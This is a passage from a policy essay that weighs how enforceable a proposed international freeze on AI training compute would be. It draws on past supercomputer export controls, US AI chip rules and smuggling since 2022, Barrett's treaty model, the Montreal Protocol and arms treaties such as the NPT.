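Buyers also got round the limit. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute, which later returned it. China allowed no inspections of exported computers until 1998, and by early 2002 the Americans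 still had about 700 to inspect, although some were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

A simpler method was to link many slow computers together. By 2000, engineers had built clusters from parts the controls did not cover, reaching about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. The Defense Department was less sure, since it found in a 2001 analysis that a cluster was less capable than a single fast computer with the same rating. Clusters were also harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

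The MIRI agreement avoids this mistake by counting the capacity of a whole cluster, but a rule can still use the wrong measure. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a formula that better reflected how modern computers worked, and set a new limit. After the change, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002 became free to export, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Officials couldn't show the auditors how they had chosen the new limit.

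The export limit was much easier to manage than the falling limit a freeze would need. Each increase made more computers legal to sell and required nothing of anyone who already owned one. If officials were late, companies lost some sales. Each cut under a freeze would outlaw equipment people had already bought, and if officials were late, somebody might train a dangerous model. Companies that lobbied for every increase in the 1990s would also have reason to oppose these cuts.

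The cuts would also have to be faster than the past increases. The American limit roughly doubled each year from 1992 to 2002. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, the limit under a freeze would have to fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. Under a law passed in 1997, the president had to justify each increase to Congress and then wait six months. The same wait before a cut would leave the limit 1.7 times too high. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids this delay by letting the agency's director-general change the limits immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

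### AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a long-term tightening, "albeit in fits and starts". In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May, after protests from companies and allied governments.

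Policy changed direction again in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that from January, officials stopped presuming they would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began deciding case by case. In November they tightened the rules on chips in other countries. So the policy went back and forth within four years under two presidents, even though it was aimed at a rival and both presidents broadly supported it.

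US export controls have cost Nvidia several billion dollars. In April 2025 the government extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion of orders. Its total sales still rose by 69% from a year earlier because customers elsewhere bought more chips. A freeze would force many of those customers to stop buying too, so Nvidia's experience is weak evidence of how a freeze would affect its business.

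Estimates of smuggling are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even with 140,000 smuggled chips, Chinese companies would have had far less computing power than American ones, so the controls still had some effect. But a hidden cluster of just 1% of those chips, or 1,400, could reach the MIRI agreement's training limit in about eight days at full speed if each chip were as fast as an H100.

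Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a New York Times report that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. American officials had required licences since 2023 for chips sold to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, and repeated this in guidance in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). It is disputed how far those rules applied to chips that were rented rather than sold.

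A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 explicitly covers renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule brings remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is about 760 H100s, 47 times the MIRI agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters. Linked data centres count as one, so the rule is harder to avoid by splitting up a cluster, as buyers could in the 1990s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

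A week after the rule took effect, unnamed people familiar with the Chinese AI company Moonshot told reporters that it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't be visible until 2027. If the forecast is right, the rule would at least halve the pace of one of China's leading developers without stopping it.

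The case of Moonshot's rival Z.AI is harder to interpret. Its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion weights, is late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing others from training on their chatbots' answers. The new chip rule could delay it further. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a model with 750 billion weights, which it says performs as well as models three or four times as large. Companies short of chips have more reason to look for efficient methods, and under a freeze such methods would make the permitted hardware more dangerous.

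The rule may also have cost data centre owners some money. The Business Times reports that Asian operators have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, though it might have dropped anyway because AI shares were falling at the same time.

China's main long-term response to American export controls is to make its own chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese developers wanted. The United States has also tried to limit demand for those chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports a warning that companies using certain Huawei chips risked penalties including prison. Nvidia's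 chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls have mainly encouraged Chinese competitors. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a country that can't buy chips does have more reason to build factories. The longer the controls last, the less a future coalition could achieve by threatening to cut off China's chip supply.

### Barrett's theory and the ozone treaty

No world government exists to force countries to keep their agreements, so the economist Scott Barrett looks for self-enforcing treaties, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. His book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) gives his fullest account of them.

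In a simple version of his model, a country that restrains itself pays a cost *c* and brings every country, itself included, a benefit *b*. If *c* is less than *b*, countries restrain themselves without a treaty. If *c* is greater than *b*, the self-enforcing treaty has *k* members, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which

k × b ≥ c

Suppose there are 100 countries, *b* is 1 and *c* is 3.5. Four countries join, and each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. None leaves, because the other three would then give up and the gain would disappear. No fifth country joins, because it gets a benefit of 4 without joining. If all 100 countries restrained themselves, each would gain 96.5, but that agreement would not last.

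A higher cost produces a larger treaty that achieves little. If *c* is 90.5, the treaty has 91 members, but each still gains only 0.5, and even full participation would gain each country only 9.5. Barrett proposes changing the payoffs by making restraint cheaper, paying countries to join or penalising those that stay out.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did all three. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for most uses, and the biggest producer, DuPont, expected to sell them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that compliance would cost the United States $21 billion over many decades. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded that cost, at about $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer.

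Poorer countries had less to gain, so richer ones paid their extra costs through a fund and gave them ten more years to comply. Members also stopped trading the chemicals with outsiders. The threat was credible because carrying it out cost members little. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent for a freeze than any of the export controls, because it bound the countries that made the chemicals it restricted. But an AI freeze would cost far more. Even if it lowered American income by only 1% after 20 years, it would by then cost more than $300 billion a year at the economy's present size. Narrow AI is the closest thing to a cheap substitute, but it can replace only some of what general AI would do.

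The ozone layer could also survive some cheating. After 2012, factories in eastern China secretly resumed making CFC-11, a banned chemical. Scientists noticed from air samples that emissions were no longer falling as expected, and traced much of the excess to the region. The emissions then dropped, and the episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, and a single run might cause a catastrophe.

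That difference could help a treaty last, at least among the few countries able to build superintelligence. In Barrett's basic model, a country that leaves a treaty still gets most of the benefit of other countries' restraint. If any one of these countries could cause a disaster by itself, any country that left would put itself at risk.

A freeze works only if governments know roughly where the danger begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on a similar problem, in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Groups that knew how much was enough usually succeeded, while groups that knew only a range nearly always failed, because members hoped that a little less would do. Governments deciding on a freeze would be more like the groups that failed, since nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence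 needs. Students playing for small sums may behave differently from governments facing extinction, but governments would face the same temptation to go slightly over an uncertain limit.

### Arms treaties and peaceful uses

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, lets countries keep the right to nuclear power and other peaceful uses, under inspection, in return for giving up nuclear weapons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites it as a model and notes that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 such countries in the 1970s, and today there are nine.

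Four of the nine nuclear-armed states acquired their weapons outside the treaty: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which left. Four exceptions in half a century is an impressive record for nuclear weapons, partly because a country with a few bombs can still be deterred from using them. The book's draft treats a single superintelligence as equally dangerous to a large nuclear war, so by its own reasoning a computing freeze with the same record would have failed.

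Giving up nuclear weapons also costs a country little economically. The weapons don't generate electricity or cure diseases, so a country can renounce them and keep nearly all the commercial value of nuclear technology. Many countries also have an American promise of protection. With AI, the most valuable model may also be the most dangerous, and an offer limited to peaceful uses would leave out much of what governments want.

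The treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, and those countries were best placed to enforce it. A freeze, by contrast, would restrict the United States and China most, because they lead in AI. Some older arms treaties did bind the strongest powers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the battleships each navy had to scrap, and it saved governments a lot of money. Navies responded by building more cruisers, whose numbers it didn't limit, and Japan let its commitments lapse at the end of 1936. Battleships had no commercial use, so no industry outside shipbuilding suffered from the treaty.

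Sharing a technology for peaceful purposes is also risky, because the recipient may use it for something else. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A coalition that gave its members supervised access to AI would keep the chips and model weights in monitored data centres, which is safer than handing over a reactor. But members would train engineers and learn to run large clusters, and they would keep those skills if they left.
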